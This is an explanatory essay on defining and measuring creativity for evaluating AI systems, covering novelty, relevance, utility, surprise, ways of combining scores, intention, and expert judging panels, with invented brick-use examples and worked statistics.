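# Defining creativity for machine evaluation: novelty, relevance, utility, and whose judgement counts

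## What "creative" usually means, and how it becomes a measurement

Creativity is the production of ideas or things that are new and, on most accounts, also good in some way. Psychologists began studying it in earnest after J. P. Guilford made it the subject of his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, and philosophers and computer scientists have since joined them. Now that generative AI systems can write text or make images on request, companies and researchers want to know whether a given system is creative and how it compares with people. The answer depends on the system's output, what the evaluator means by "creative", how that meaning becomes a score, and who does the scoring.

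### Four replies about a brick

In an invented example, a tester asks several hundred people to name a use for a brick, and most of them mention building. Four of the replies are "build a wall", "qvl trub ozz", "heat the brick, wrap it in a towel and warm the foot of a bed with it", and "use it as a lifebuoy". Only "build a wall" appears more than once. The table shows which of these replies count as creative under three definitions.

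| Reply | Novelty alone | Novelty plus relevance | Novelty plus utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | No | No | No |
| "qvl trub ozz" | Yes | No | No |
| Bed warmer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifebuoy | Yes | Yes | No |

An evaluator who requires only novelty finds three creative replies. Adding relevance leaves two, and adding utility leaves one. The lifebuoy reply is relevant, since it names something to do with a brick, but it isn't useful because the brick would sink. Simonton's lecture slides *What Is a Creative Idea?* make the same point with a bank safe made of soap bubbles.

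Guilford's Alternative Uses Test asks people for creative uses of a common object. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), a study of how to make language models' ideas more varied, gives brick, paperclip and fork as its standard objects. Real replies are harder to classify than invented ones. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that compares people and models on creative tasks, reproduces brick replies from its top scorers. One person suggested using the brick as a visual aid to explain to parents why they cannot activate an old phone. A model suggested a reusable dinner plate that guarantees nobody will ask for leftovers. Both uses are possible but not very practical. Their merit is that they are funny, and whether that makes them more creative depends on the definition.

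### The standard definition

Most psychologists would judge the brick replies by some version of what they call the standard definition, under which a thing is creative if it is both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger summarised it in those terms in 2012 and credited Morris Stein with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1953. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* quotes Stein's description of a novel work that is accepted as "tenable or useful or satisfying by a ...".

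Definitions of creativity usually require more than novelty, for a reason Frank Barron gave in 1955. Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, reports his warning that a rare answer may come from ignorance, randomness or delusion, so rarity alone would let in replies like "qvl trub ozz". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces this concern to Immanuel Kant, who observed that "there can be original nonsense".

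Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, called the two-part formula by far the most common in the research literature. *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems* describes a survey by Sarkar and Chakrabarti, who analysed more than 200 definitions and found that the indicators of creativity fell into two groups, novelty and value. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, is more sceptical of the consensus. Researchers have described the second part as "correct", "good", "useful", "relevant" and "worthwhile and compelling", which mean different things, and Colin suspects that the definition is widely accepted because it is vague enough to leave these disagreements unresolved.

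Between 1953 and 2012, the formula also lost Stein's references to the group that accepts a work and the time at which it does so. Runco and Jaeger acknowledged, in a passage that Colin quotes, that "originality and effectiveness" fixes the criteria but leaves open who should apply them.

### Relevance, utility and value

A reply is relevant if it fits the task, prompt or context. Psychologists often call this appropriateness. A reply has utility if it would serve a purpose for someone, which is a stricter requirement. Recent work on language models treats relevance and utility in at least four ways, and the lifebuoy is judged differently under each.

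*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), which tries to get more varied ideas out of models by giving them different personas, treats relevance and utility as separate steps. A screening step removes anything that is not a genuine use of the object. A rater then scores each remaining use from 1 to 5 for how usable the object is for that purpose. A book used as a fishing float gets 1 because it would not stay afloat, and a brick used as a lifebuoy would presumably get the same. Uses that need no adaptation get 5, including the object's intended use, so building a wall with bricks scores higher than using one as a bed warmer. "Utility" here is close to feasibility, and it is highest for the uses that tend to be least novel, so the utility score cannot stand in for a creativity score.

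*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a study that trains models on word-association tasks, instructs the judge to reject both irrelevant and impossible uses as invalid, so the lifebuoy would not receive a utility score. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines usefulness as "the relevance and applicability to the context". A rater would have difficulty applying this definition to the lifebuoy, which is relevant but not applicable.

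*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses relevance as a gate. Models list words in response to a cue word, and a model's novelty score counts as its creativity score only if its lists meet a minimum level of fit to the cue. Fitting the cue better than that doesn't raise the creativity score, though the study also plots fit against novelty to show how models trade one for the other. A gate like this easily filters out nonsense, but it is of little help in judging whether an answer is good.

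Value covers whatever makes a novel thing good, which includes much more than utility. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose work shaped much of the research on computer creativity, writes in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that a valuable idea may be interesting, useful, beautiful, simple or richly complex. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), she remarked that nobody could say how many meanings "valuable" has, and that the meanings change. For example, few people will now proudly admit to having worn a beehive hairdo. In their survey *Creativity in AI* (2024), Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues conclude that evaluators must fit the measure to the field, using something like beauty for visual art and logical correctness for science. A "value" score for a poem therefore has little in common with one for a proof. Value also depends on purpose, so the brick dinner plate has value as a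 joke but almost none as crockery. Some writers would drop value from the definition, and others would add surprise as a criterion.

### New compared with what

Novelty is harder to measure than it looks because it depends on what a product is compared with. MacKinnon, Edwards and Faris, in the encyclopedia article *Creativity* (updated 2018), write that the novelty of a product is "always relative to a given population of products", which is called the reference set. In the brick example, the reference set was the other people's replies, and the bed warmer was unique among them. It is not new in the history of housekeeping, because people warmed beds with hot bricks long before electric blankets.

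Boden distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is H-creative (historically creative) if, in addition, nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, so the girl's remark is P-creative but not H-creative, and Boden thinks it would be wrong to deny her credit. The encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of creativity applies the same reasoning to Isaac Newton, whose calculus would have been creative even if Gottfried Leibniz had reached it earlier.

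The case for calling the girl creative depends on her not having read the play. A language model trained on vast amounts of text has very probably processed *Macbeth* and a good deal of commentary on it, so it is unclear what "new to the model" would mean. Boden adds that the girl deserves less credit if an adult had been encouraging her to speak figuratively and giving her the key ideas. Users do much the same with models when they write detailed prompts.

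H-creativity avoids these puzzles, but its reference set is everything anyone has ever thought. No one can search all of that, and Boden's definition includes the qualification "so far as we know". Patent offices face the same problem. Boden's example of an H-creative program, from the early 1980s, produced a design for a three-dimensional silicon chip that won a patent, which required that the invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the art.

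Colin treats both halves of the standard definition of creativity as relative. Originality is relative to a context, meaning a group or a history, and effectiveness is relative to a norm, meaning somebody's goals or values. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, made a tool to reach food without having made one before or seen another crow do so, which made her original in her own context and effective by her own norm. Vincent van Gogh's reputation depends on the history of art and on the taste of later critics. Colin considers it legitimate to call both creative, provided the speaker states which context and norm apply.

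### Product, process and person

The word "creative" can describe a product (a design, a theory, a reply about a brick), the process that led to it, or the person who made it. Most definitions start from the product and treat processes and people as creative to the extent that they yield creative products. Stein saw that this overlooks creative processes that have ordinary results. In a passage that Abraham quotes, a child fixing the bell on a tricycle for the first time may go through stages of thought much like a genius's, although the result is only a working bell.

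Whether a machine counts as creative depends on whether the definition applies to products or to processes. Runco (2025), in a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, sets out both readings of the standard definition, which he helped establish. If originality and effectiveness are tests of products, AI output often passes, and Runco lists several studies that reached that conclusion. If they describe what a creative process must achieve, Runco thinks AI fails, because human creators express a self, choose deliberately and find problems that nobody set them. He takes the success of machines on the product test as a sign that the definition is too liberal.

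That last step needs independent support, or it only changes the definition to exclude something that met the old one. Runco argues that psychologists want to explain and teach creativity, and they can learn little from a finished product about how it was made. A teacher, for example, should care whether a student copied a polished essay or wrote a rougher one that contains far more of their own thinking. The argument has less force for a publisher choosing a cover image, who needs one that is fresh and suits the book.

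Claims about the "person" need care too. MacKinnon and colleagues complained that nobody had clearly shown that scores on creative-thinking tests predict performance in actual creative work. Similarly, showing that a model can write unusual uses for a brick doesn't establish that the model is creative.

### Criteria, measure and judge

Anyone who evaluates creativity chooses criteria, a measure and a judge. The criteria define what counts as creative, and may be one or more of novelty against a reference set, relevance, utility and surprise. The measure turns the criteria into data through ratings on a scale, choices between pairs of works, or an automatic metric, which is a score that a formula computes from the output without a rater. The judge may be an expert with training or standing in the field, a lay person without either, or a model judge, which is a language model that rates work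 in place of a person.

The judging instructions in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* set out the criteria, the measure and the judge. The criteria are originality, diversity and validity. The measure is one mark from 1 to 5 for a set of five uses, so a set with one bed warmer and four kinds of wall would get 3 at best. The judge is a language model, which the instructions address as an expert. Changing any of the three may change the mark, so two studies with the same criteria may still produce different marks. *Breaking Homogeneity* and *CreativityNeuro* both take their scoring of uses from a 2022 study by Stevenson and colleagues, but the former gives the utility scale to a language model, whereas the latter recruited 720 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants.

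Many studies also blind their judges to who or what made the work. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* withheld authorship from both its human raters and its model judge. An attentive judge might still guess authorship from style. In the brick replies in *AGC-Bench*, for example, people tended towards casual, idiomatic phrasing and models towards literary or technical elaboration.

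### Three statistics

Evaluators commonly report their results as one of three numbers. The figures below are invented.

A rank correlation measures how closely two judges agree on the order of a set of works, from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Suppose a model judge ranks five stories as an expert does, except that it swaps the top two with each other and does the same with the bottom two. Spearman's coefficient, based on the differences in rank, is 0.8. Kendall's, based on how many pairs of stories both judges order alike (eight of ten here), is 0.6. Neither coefficient changes if a judge adds two points to every mark, so neither shows whether one judge is more generous than the other.

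Kappa measures how often two judges agree, corrected for chance. If they agree on 80 of 100 answers and each calls half the answers creative, chance alone would produce about 50 agreements, and kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6. If each calls only 20 answers creative, chance would produce about 68 agreements, and kappa falls to 12/32, about 0.38. Judges who rarely call an answer creative can therefore agree on most answers and still agree little about which ones are creative.

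An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of making a particular choice. If 20 of 100 experts prefer a machine's text to a person's, their odds of preferring it are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 50 of 100 lay readers prefer it, their odds are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio for experts against lay readers is 0.25 divided by 1, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In this example, experts are 40 per cent as likely as lay readers to choose the machine's text (20 in 100 against 50 in 100), not a quarter as likely, as the odds ratio might suggest.

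## Proposals to add, combine or drop criteria

Most alternatives to the standard definition start from a case it seems to get wrong. Simonton used two men who invented the same water wheel, and an aeroplane built out of cinder blocks. The psychologist Robert Weisberg used a painter whom hardly anyone admired until after his death, and the philosopher Berys Gaut used a set of paints knocked over by accident. Each case supports a different change to the definition, and some of these changes matter far more than others for judging a machine.

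### Adding surprise

Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She is mainly interested in how an idea comes to be surprising, and links three kinds of surprise to three ways of having ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has examples of each. Niels Bohr combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way when he compared the atom to the solar system. Charles Dickens explored what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, when he described Scrooge by putting seven adjectives in front of one noun, which English grammar had always allowed. Arnold Schoenberg changed the rules by dropping the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key, and so wrote music that had been impossible under the old system.

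Simonton took his third criterion, surprise, from patent law. The US Patent Office grants a patent only if an invention is new, useful and nonobvious, and "surprise" is his name for nonobviousness. He thinks "novelty" in the usual two-part definition combines two properties, which his lecture slides *Little-c creativity, Big-C Creativity* separate. Originality is how unlikely a person was to think of the idea. Surprise is how little reason the person had, before trying the idea, to expect it to work. Someone who solves an equation with the quadratic formula may arrive at an improbable answer, but it isn't surprising, because they knew beforehand that the formula would work. Conversely, Simonton remarks that Lady Gaga posing for photographs without make-up was surprising but not novel.

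He writes this as c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is the probability of having the idea, u is its utility and v is the prior expectation that it will work. An idea with p = 0.1 and u = 0.9 scores 0.73 if the thinker had little idea whether it would work (v = 0.1), and 0.08 if the thinker was nearly certain (v = 0.9). Without the factor (1 − v), it would score 0.81 in both cases.

Simonton's best evidence for adding surprise to novelty and usefulness is a water wheel that two inventors, Hesse and Pelton, devised independently for the California goldfields in the 1870s. According to *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Hesse saw the wheel as a fairly obvious extension of an earlier invention and did not bother to apply for a patent. Pelton started from a different point and got the key insight from a chance event involving splashing water. The wheels were identical, so they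 were equally useful, and each man thought his own was new. Simonton concludes that Pelton's was more creative because it surprised its inventor more. A definition based only on novelty and usefulness would rate the two equally creative.

But if identical wheels get different scores, surprise cannot be a property of the wheel. *Automating Creativity* (Huang and Rust, 2024) defines novelty by comparing a thing with what already exists, and surprise by comparing it with what the evaluator expected. Simonton accepts this distinction. He gives every criterion a personal value, which the creator supplies, and a public one, which comes from outsiders such as patent examiners. This is consistent, but it weakens his example. An examiner would have found the two wheels equally obvious or equally surprising, so Pelton's higher score exists only from the inventors' own points of view.

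Simonton's other historical case compares two explanations of why the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that moving objects contract, and Albert Einstein's special relativity gives equivalent equations. Simonton treats the two explanations as equally novel and useful, but counts Einstein's as more creative because it did not grow out of classical physics. A defender of two criteria can answer this case differently, by denying that the explanations are equally useful. Boden counts simplicity as a kind of value, and a theory that does without the ether may be better as well as more surprising.

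*Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* points out that patent law has a fourth requirement, that an invention belong to an eligible category. Mathematical methods do not qualify, however new and useful they are. Simonton borrows the other three requirements but not this one, so the objection counts more against the patent analogy than against his definition.

Surprise is harder to capture when a program does the scoring. Ismayilzada and colleagues adopt the three-part definition in their survey and describe a 2014 metric for stories that scores novelty and surprise separately. Novelty depends on how far apart in meaning a story's main terms are, compared with those of other stories. Surprise is the average distance in meaning between one fragment of the story and the next. The calculation doesn't use anyone's expectations, and a story that jumped from topic to topic would presumably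 score well on surprise.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

Evaluators who use several criteria have to combine the scores into one. The table shows three ways of doing this for four ideas, each scored from 0 to 1 on originality and utility. The first two ideas are Simonton's.

| Idea | Originality | Utility | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane made of cinder blocks | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
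| Wheel, reinvented today | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Very original, almost useless | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Middling on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All four have the same average score. Simonton thinks this is absurd, since the aeroplane can't fly and the wheel isn't new. If both criteria are necessary, a zero on either should make the total zero, which is what happens when the scores are multiplied. Multiplying also makes high scores rare, because an idea has to do well on every criterion. When Simonton generated 10,000 imaginary ideas with random values for originality, utility and surprise, very few had a high product. He sees this as a reason to multiply, because highly creative ideas are rare in reality.

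Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, agree that scores for originality and utility should not be added, but they also object to simply multiplying them. In their view, an idea that scores 0.5 on both criteria should score 0.5 overall, but the product is 0.25. If originality and utility are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 85 per cent of ideas score 0.5 or less. Kim and Runco prefer the geometric mean, which for two criteria is the square root of the product. A zero on either criterion still gives zero overall, and two scores of 0.5 give 0.5.

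Taking the square root of every score leaves their order unchanged, so an evaluator who only wants to know which of two ideas is more creative gets the same answer either way. The weights that Kim and Runco attach to the criteria matter more. With equal weights, an idea that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for utility gets 0.3, as does one that scores the reverse. If utility carries 70 per cent of the weight, the more original idea falls to 0.19 and the more useful one rises to 0.47. Kim and Runco suggest that such a weighting might suit an East Asian setting, and that pure science might favour originality and surprise. These are illustrations rather than measurements, so anyone who uses the formula has to defend the weights separately.

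Multiplying scores also requires a true zero, which common rating scales lack. On a scale from 1 to 5, an idea with marks of 5 and 1 beats one with marks of 2 and 2, by 5 to 4. If the same scale is renumbered from 0 to 4, the first idea loses by 0 to 1, although the raters' opinions haven't changed. Renumbering doesn't affect how averages rank the ideas. Kim and Runco also cite research in which additive scores were more reliable, while multiplicative ones better captured the rare outstanding idea. Averaging is therefore a defensible choice for a study of ordinary ideas, as long as another step first removes those that are original but useless.

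### Dropping value

Weisberg defines a creative product as one that is novel and that somebody produced intentionally, whether or not anyone ever values it. He leaves out value because he wants a product's classification to stay the same when opinions change. He compares Vincent van Gogh, who died poor and unknown in 1890, with Ernest Meissonier, a painter who won prizes every year at the Paris Salon but was close to obscurity by the middle of the twentieth century. If creativity requires value, and value depends on what people think, then van Gogh became creative after his death and Meissonier gradually stopped being creative.

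Brandt (2021), in *Defining Creativity*, reaches a similar conclusion from the arts. He argues that the standard definition works well in fields where people can check value empirically. In the arts, judgements conflict and may take a long time to settle, and artists have to commit to something new long before anybody else can judge it. Brandt would remove utility from the definition and study the making of a work separately from its reception. He also observes, as Abraham reports, that novelty is sometimes what gives an artwork its value. In those cases, multiplying novelty by value partly counts the same quality twice.

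*Improbable Creativity* (Dorin and Korb, 2009), a paper on computer creativity, proposes a definition of creativity that does not depend on cultural appropriateness or the perceived value of what a creator makes.

The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue against the value condition with the example of an elaborate torture device that kills its victims before they have suffered much. Earlier writers had dealt with wicked inventions by requiring only that a creative thing be effective for its intended purpose, or good of its kind. This device is neither, but Hills and Bird still think it may be creative. Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, holds that "creative" is a thick concept, one that both describes and praises, so removing the praise would change the concept. A defender of value could also say that we admire the device for its ingenuity, which would count as value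 on Boden's broad understanding of the word, though not as utility.

A more practical objection is that random noise is novel, so "qvl trub ozz" would count as creative after all. Weisberg's word "intentional" is supposed to prevent this. It excludes a cat walking across a keyboard, but not a person who deliberately types a string of letters that nobody has typed before, which takes seconds. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* makes the point with sentences borrowed from Boden, including one about thirty-three blind, purple-spotted giant hedgehogs living in the Tower of London. These sentences are new and deliberate but pointless. Weisberg has acknowledged that his definition includes novel products of no value to anyone. Barron's warning covered these as well as accidental products.

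Abraham argues that if the intention has to be conscious, the definition may exclude a good deal of art. Tchaikovsky, for example, wrote in 1878 that the germ of a composition comes "suddenly and unexpectedly". Abraham would keep a second criterion but replace "useful" with "satisfying", one of Stein's original terms, which a maker can apply as well as an audience can. If she invents an anchovy cocktail that pleases nobody else, it is still novel and satisfying to her.

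An evaluator can keep value as a criterion despite Van Gogh's case by taking Colin's advice and stating whose norm applies. Novelty is also less stable than Weisberg needs it to be, since the discovery of a forgotten earlier work may overturn a claim to historical originality. The problem with leaving value out of the definition is clearest with machines. A program that emits random words is hard to beat for novelty, and a random baseline outscored language models on one word test that measured only novelty.

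### Requiring intention in the maker

The standard argument for considering the maker is Gaut's example of an accident. Someone walking through a studio knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but Gaut says the person wasn't creative, because the result was pure luck. Other philosophers add that we don't call a sunset creative, and that "creative" is a term of praise, which nobody earns by accident. They conclude that creativity requires intentional agency. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) describe this as acting on goals that the agent consciously represents and desires. On the usual view, no current AI system meets this requirement.

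Pearson and colleagues want to abandon the intention condition altogether, partly because of how people use the word "creative". They counted phrases in Google Books and a large collection of online news, and found that "creative AI" had become much more common, with a sharp rise in books from about 2017. They concede that some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also name software for creative work without calling the software creative, so the counts are weak evidence. A better argument is that several philosophers, including Peter Langland-Hassan, now call AI creative while expressly assuming that it has no intentions. Gaut could answer that these philosophers are misusing the word, but Pearson and colleagues prefer a theory that explains the usage to one that dismisses so much of it as a mistake.

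Definitions that don't require intention still have to explain why accidentally spilling paint is not creative. Langland-Hassan suggests that a creative system is tuned. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, which is no accident even if you did not intend that particular sound. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and experience tunes a songwriter. Pearson and colleagues consider this too loose. A machine that produced one fine painting and then broke down might have been lucky, and one that kept producing the same painting would not be creative. They therefore define creativity as an ability, which the person who spilled the paint lacks. The system must be organised so that it could produce further novel and valuable things, and not by chance.

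Since nobody can observe this organisation directly, an evaluator has to infer it. Repeated success is good evidence, and so is output that varies without being random. It also helps to know that somebody designed the system for the task, or to see it adapt to an obstacle. Intentions are also evidence. A painter who says what she is going to do, does it and then explains how has given strong evidence of ability. Pearson and colleagues therefore treat intention as a sign of creativity, especially useful in people, but never require it.

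An obvious worry is the artist who produces a single masterpiece. Pearson and colleagues discuss Emily Brontë, whose *Wuthering Heights* was plainly no fluke. The novel took a long time and involved countless smaller creative feats, and biographical documents show that Brontë planned it. They infer that she could have written other good books had she lived. The reply works, but Brontë's planning is part of the evidence, so it relies substantially on intention in the very case where repetition is missing. A machine that had produced only one good thing would be harder to defend as creative.

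An evaluator can apply this account by asking a model for fifty poems on different subjects, since one good poem is weak evidence of its ability. The evaluator can also tell the model that a story is dull and see whether the next version is better.

Kim and Runco instead allow extra factors in their formula. One is intentionality or authenticity, which they set at zero for anything AI makes unaided. Because the formula multiplies its factors, the total is then zero, however original and useful the product is. The total can stay above zero if a person directs the work and the AI only helps to carry it out. Scoring intention conflicts with their description of the formula as a measure of products and their warning against confusing products with processes, since the maker's intention is part of the process. Two identical poems could score 0 and 0.9 depending on how they were made. The zero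 total also depends on their assumption that the factor is exactly zero, and the formula adds no evidence about machines to support it. If an evaluator put a machine's intentionality at 0.01 and gave its poem full marks on three other equally weighted criteria, the total would be 0.32.

There is little evidence on how people connect intention with creativity. In a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, which Pearson and colleagues discuss, people rated artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. The survey does not show that people judge agency first, but its results are a reason for evaluators to hide who made a work when they want only the work judged.

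### Whether there is a judge at all

Some of these disagreements arise because the parties use different definitions without noticing. Colin finds that "originality and effectiveness" leaves the context and norm unstated, and also leaves open whether creativity involves a judge. Once a researcher has fixed a context and a norm, there may be nothing left to judge. For example, Betty the crow had either made such a tool before or not, and the tool either reached the food or didn't. In the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's view, however, van Gogh's creativity came into being when enough art experts felt that the paintings had something important to contribute.

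Colin asks why Csikszentmihalyi does not simply say that van Gogh was uncreative by the norms of his contemporaries and creative by later ones. He suspects it is because creators can change the norms by which others judge them. Colin quotes Marcel Proust, who compared an original painter to an oculist. The treatment is not always pleasant, but afterwards people who had refused to see women in Renoir's paintings see Renoirs in the street. On this view, the work a panel judges may change the panel's standards. As a drawback of the view, Colin notes that if creativity exists only between a creator and a community, psychologists cannot find it by testing one person in a laboratory.

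The same split appears in work on creative machines. Colin contrasts a 2006 framework by Geraint Wiggins, which fits best with assessing a system from its own point of view, with a 2011 framework by Simon Colton, John Charnley and Alison Pease, which brings in a spectator. A program that produced things new to itself and met its own goals, but left every spectator unmoved, would be creative only from its own point of view. Colin considers the two approaches complementary, since a definition is "a matter of convention, not of fact".

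Simonton would accept only part of this, because the choice of convention has consequences. He gives the example of expertise. If creativity is novelty times utility, an expert who applies existing knowledge to produce something new and useful is not penalized for relying on that knowledge. If surprise is added as a third factor, an idea that follows entirely from what the expert already knew scores zero. Researchers who adopted different conventions could therefore study the same scientists and disagree about whether expertise helps creativity.

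### Which disputes change the verdict on a machine

Suppose that a language model, rather than a person, had suggested warming a bed with a hot brick. Some of the disputes are only about words or scales and would not change how the suggestion is judged. With equal weights, the product and the geometric mean give it the same rank among its rivals. It also meets both Abraham's criterion, "satisfying", and the usual one, "useful", because the brick would keep the person warm.

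Adding surprise as a criterion could change the verdict, depending on the tester. A tester who had read about old households would have seen the idea before, while another might be delighted by it. The same is true of a person's reply, so the criterion makes the result less certain but is no harder on machines. The method of combining scores matters more when evaluators compare systems, since a model with wild ideas and one with steady ideas may tie if evaluators average the scores but end up far apart if they multiply them. Dropping value as a criterion would put the wild model ahead of the steady one, and would probably put a generator of random letters ahead of both.

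Intention is an unusual criterion because it affects the judgement of every machine at once, and no reply about a brick can show whether a machine has it. Under Weisberg's definition and the four-factor version of Kim and Runco's formula, the bed warmer would not count as creative if the model has no intentions, but the same sentence from a person would. Pearson and colleagues would ask for more replies before calling the model creative. A jury deciding who deserves a prize for the idea has to consider intention, but someone who only wants to use up bricks can ignore it, like the publisher choosing a cover image.

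## Letting qualified observers decide

The social psychologist Teresa Amabile found a way to measure creativity without settling any of these disputes. In 1982 she proposed that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people familiar with its field, independently agree that it is. In her method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, researchers ask such observers how creative each product in a set is and check whether their answers match. Amabile had her own version of the standard definition, but she used it only for theory and did not give it to the judges.

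According to Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, psychologists had designed most earlier tests to measure differences between people, but Amabile needed a method for experiments on how surroundings affect anybody's work. In one early experiment, university students made paper collages, and those who expected art experts to evaluate them generally made less creative ones. She only had to compare groups of collages within a single study, and some of the method's limits come from that purpose.

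### The procedure

Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe the steps.

1. Set an open-ended task that ends in a product. In the collage studies, participants had about 15 minutes to glue coloured paper into a design that made them feel silly.
2. Choose judges who know the field and have roughly equal experience of it. They need not have produced highly creative work themselves.
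3. Give the judges no definition, rubric or training, and don't let them confer.
4. Show each judge the products in a different random order. Otherwise judges might agree only because they all got tired at the same point.
5. Ask for ratings relative to the other products in the batch, rather than to the greatest works in the field.
6. If the task is new, also ask for ratings of technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal. These show whether "creative" is just the judges' word for "well made" or "I like it".
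7. Calculate the reliability of the ratings. If it is 0.70 or higher, average each product's ratings to get its creativity score.

Amabile originally calculated reliability as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. If r is 0.2, which is weak agreement, five judges have a reliability of 0.56, ten have 0.71 and twenty have 0.83. Reliability here measures how dependable the panel's average is, so a large panel can pass a reliability test even if its members often disagree.

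The researcher doesn't have to define novelty or value, or decide whether to multiply or average them. Each judge's reference set is whatever that judge has seen. One judge may care about surprise and another about craft, and the researcher doesn't need to know this. The scores come without reasons, although later studies have linked some physical features of collages and verbal features of stories to high ratings.

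Because judges rate items relative to the others in the batch, scores from different panels can't be compared. A poem that gets 5 out of 6 in a weak batch might get 3 in a strong one. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, describe putting some of the same items in every batch as a partial remedy. Anyone ranking language models by sending each new model's poems to a new panel would need to do the same.

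### Poets, fiction writers and students

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers have often used students as judges instead. The psychologists James Kaufman and John Baer, with colleagues, tested whether this works. They had 205 college students write a "SciFaiku", a haiku-like poem about science fiction, and a short story online, with ten minutes for each.

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten published poets rated the poems. In the 2009 paper, ten writers, most of them with graduate degrees in creative writing or English, rated the stories. A group of 106 students who had written none of the poems or stories also rated both sets. They were apparently the same people in both studies, since the two papers describe student judges identical in number, sex and average age.

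| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average rating | 3.09 | 4.50 |
| Students' average rating | 4.47 | 4.79 |
| Reliability of the 10 experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of all the students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reliability of the students, adjusted to a panel of 10 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' ratings | 0.22 | 0.71 |

After adjusting for the number of judges, the poets are more reliable than the students, though the students' unadjusted reliability is higher. By the formula, the ratings of two randomly chosen poets would correlate at about 0.33 on the poems, and those of two students at about 0.12. A panel of roughly 20 students would still reach a reliability of 0.70 on either task.

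Averaging over 106 students removed most of the noise from their ratings, but the averages still agreed poorly with the poets' ratings. If both groups had applied the same standard, averages this reliable would have correlated at almost 0.9. They correlated at 0.22, so the students were applying a different standard. For fiction, the correlation was 0.71, which Kaufman and Baer later judged possibly good enough for comparing groups in research but unacceptable for high-stakes decisions about individuals.

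The student ratings call for some caution. The instructions asked the poetry judges to spread the poems roughly evenly over a scale from 1 to 6, which would give an average of 3.5. The students' average was 4.47, so many of them probably did not do this. The paper also lists an average student rating of 6.88 for one poem, which is impossible on that scale. Neither problem explains why the students ordered the poems differently from the poets.

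Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students came closer to the experts on fiction because most people read stories and few read poetry, but they did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that the poets were not really experts in SciFaiku. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, raise a similar objection to an earlier study by Amabile, in which poets and educated non-poets agreed closely (0.80) about five-line poems called cinquains. Kaufman and Baer point out that poets seldom write cinquains, so it is unclear who the experts on them would be.

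The result of evaluating a machine's poems could depend on whether the judges are poets or students. Trained writers and general readers have also disagreed about prose written by AI.

### The field as gatekeeper

Csikszentmihalyi's theory makes expert judgement part of creativity, not only a convenient way to measure it. He described creativity as the product of a domain, a person and a field. The domain is a body of symbols and rules, such as the conventions of painting. The person introduces something new into the domain, and the field consists of the experts who decide whether to accept it. He thought, for example, that van Gogh's creativity began when art experts recognised it.

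Amabile's panel can be seen as a small sample of the field, except that her judges are not allowed to confer. Critics, editors and prize committees argue, read each other's opinions and sometimes change their minds. Keeping the judges independent prevents one forceful judge from deciding the outcome, but it also excludes the process by which a field learns to see merit in unfamiliar work.

A field may therefore be slow to recognise its most important work. Kaufman and Baer point out the paradox of asking experts to judge creations that might change the rules on which the experts' own standing depends. A 1978 study of reactions to Darwin's *Origin of Species* supported the idea that younger scientists accept new theories more readily, but a 1995 study found the opposite. Kaufman and Baer accept that experts in another period might judge differently, but still consider contemporary experts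 the best judges available. Their position is reasonable for a student's poem, which is unlikely to change a field's rules, but harder to accept for a system whose admirers say it has produced a new kind of art.

The theory sets no conditions on the maker's mind, so a machine could qualify as creative as soon as a field accepted its work. But if every gallery refused machine-made pictures on principle, no such picture could be creative, however good. Blind evaluation avoids this result, though the judges must then assess work without knowing the artist, which a real field would seldom do.

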